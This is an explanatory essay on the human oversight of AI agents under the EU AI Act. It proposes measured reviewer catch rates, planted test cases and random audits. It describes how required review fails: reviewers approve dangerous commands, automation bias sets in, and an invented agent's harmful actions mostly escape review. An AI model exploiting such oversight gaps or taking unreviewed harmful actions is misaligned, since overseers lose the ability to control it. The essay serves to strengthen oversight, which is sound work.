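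In a report on agent risks that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent shows it is reliable. They don't specify how much evidence is enough or who should judge it, and they acknowledge that governance lags behind how organisations grant autonomy. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments by 9 March 2026 on topics including human supervision and escalation, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards*. The National Law Review expects this work to inform voluntary guidelines.

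None of these rules and recommendations requires organisations to check a random sample of unreviewed actions, so an organisation could follow them closely and still not know how often its agents' unreviewed actions cause harm.

### When required review becomes a formality

Some critics doubt that requiring human review achieves much. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide and when they must step in. Those records are better evidence, but a company could keep all of them and still have a reviewer who approves everything.

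*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the problem gets worse as AI improves, because people trust an accurate system more and become less likely to notice its failures. The essay criticises Article 14 for not seriously addressing this. The current text mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Anthropic's testers could have met that requirement and still approved most of the dangerous commands.

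A rule could instead require a minimum measured catch rate rather than a number of reviews. Suppose it required 95% confidence that a reviewer catches more than 80% of harmful actions. A reviewer could pass by catching 14 out of 14 planted cases, because someone with a true catch rate of 80% would do that only 4% of the time (0.8¹⁴). But a reviewer who catches 95% of harmful actions would fail this test about half the time. A test with 60 cases and up to six misses allowed meets the same standard, and the 95% reviewer would pass it 97% of the time. At three planted cases a week, the longer test would take 20 weeks, so an organisation might pool the results of several reviewers who do the same work.

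A catch rate requirement isn't enough by itself, because it covers only the actions that reach a reviewer. After the invented organisation dropped band B, only 20 of its agent's 81 harmful actions a week reached a reviewer. At a catch rate of 95%, reviewers would stop 19 of the 81, or 23%. A useful rule would therefore also set an upper limit on the unreviewed harm rate, and an organisation would have to audit unreviewed actions to show it had met that limit.

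Such a rule might favour automated reviewers over people. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check caught far more than the testers did, so a rule that simply required human approval would have favoured the weaker reviewer. But planted cases cover only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, and people still need the authority to stop an agent when something unexpected happens. Article 14 protects that authority, and an overseer can have it without approving every action.

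The EU could add measured catch rates and random audits to its advice without amending the Act again. The amended Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and the guidelines could explain what evidence would show that oversight is effective.
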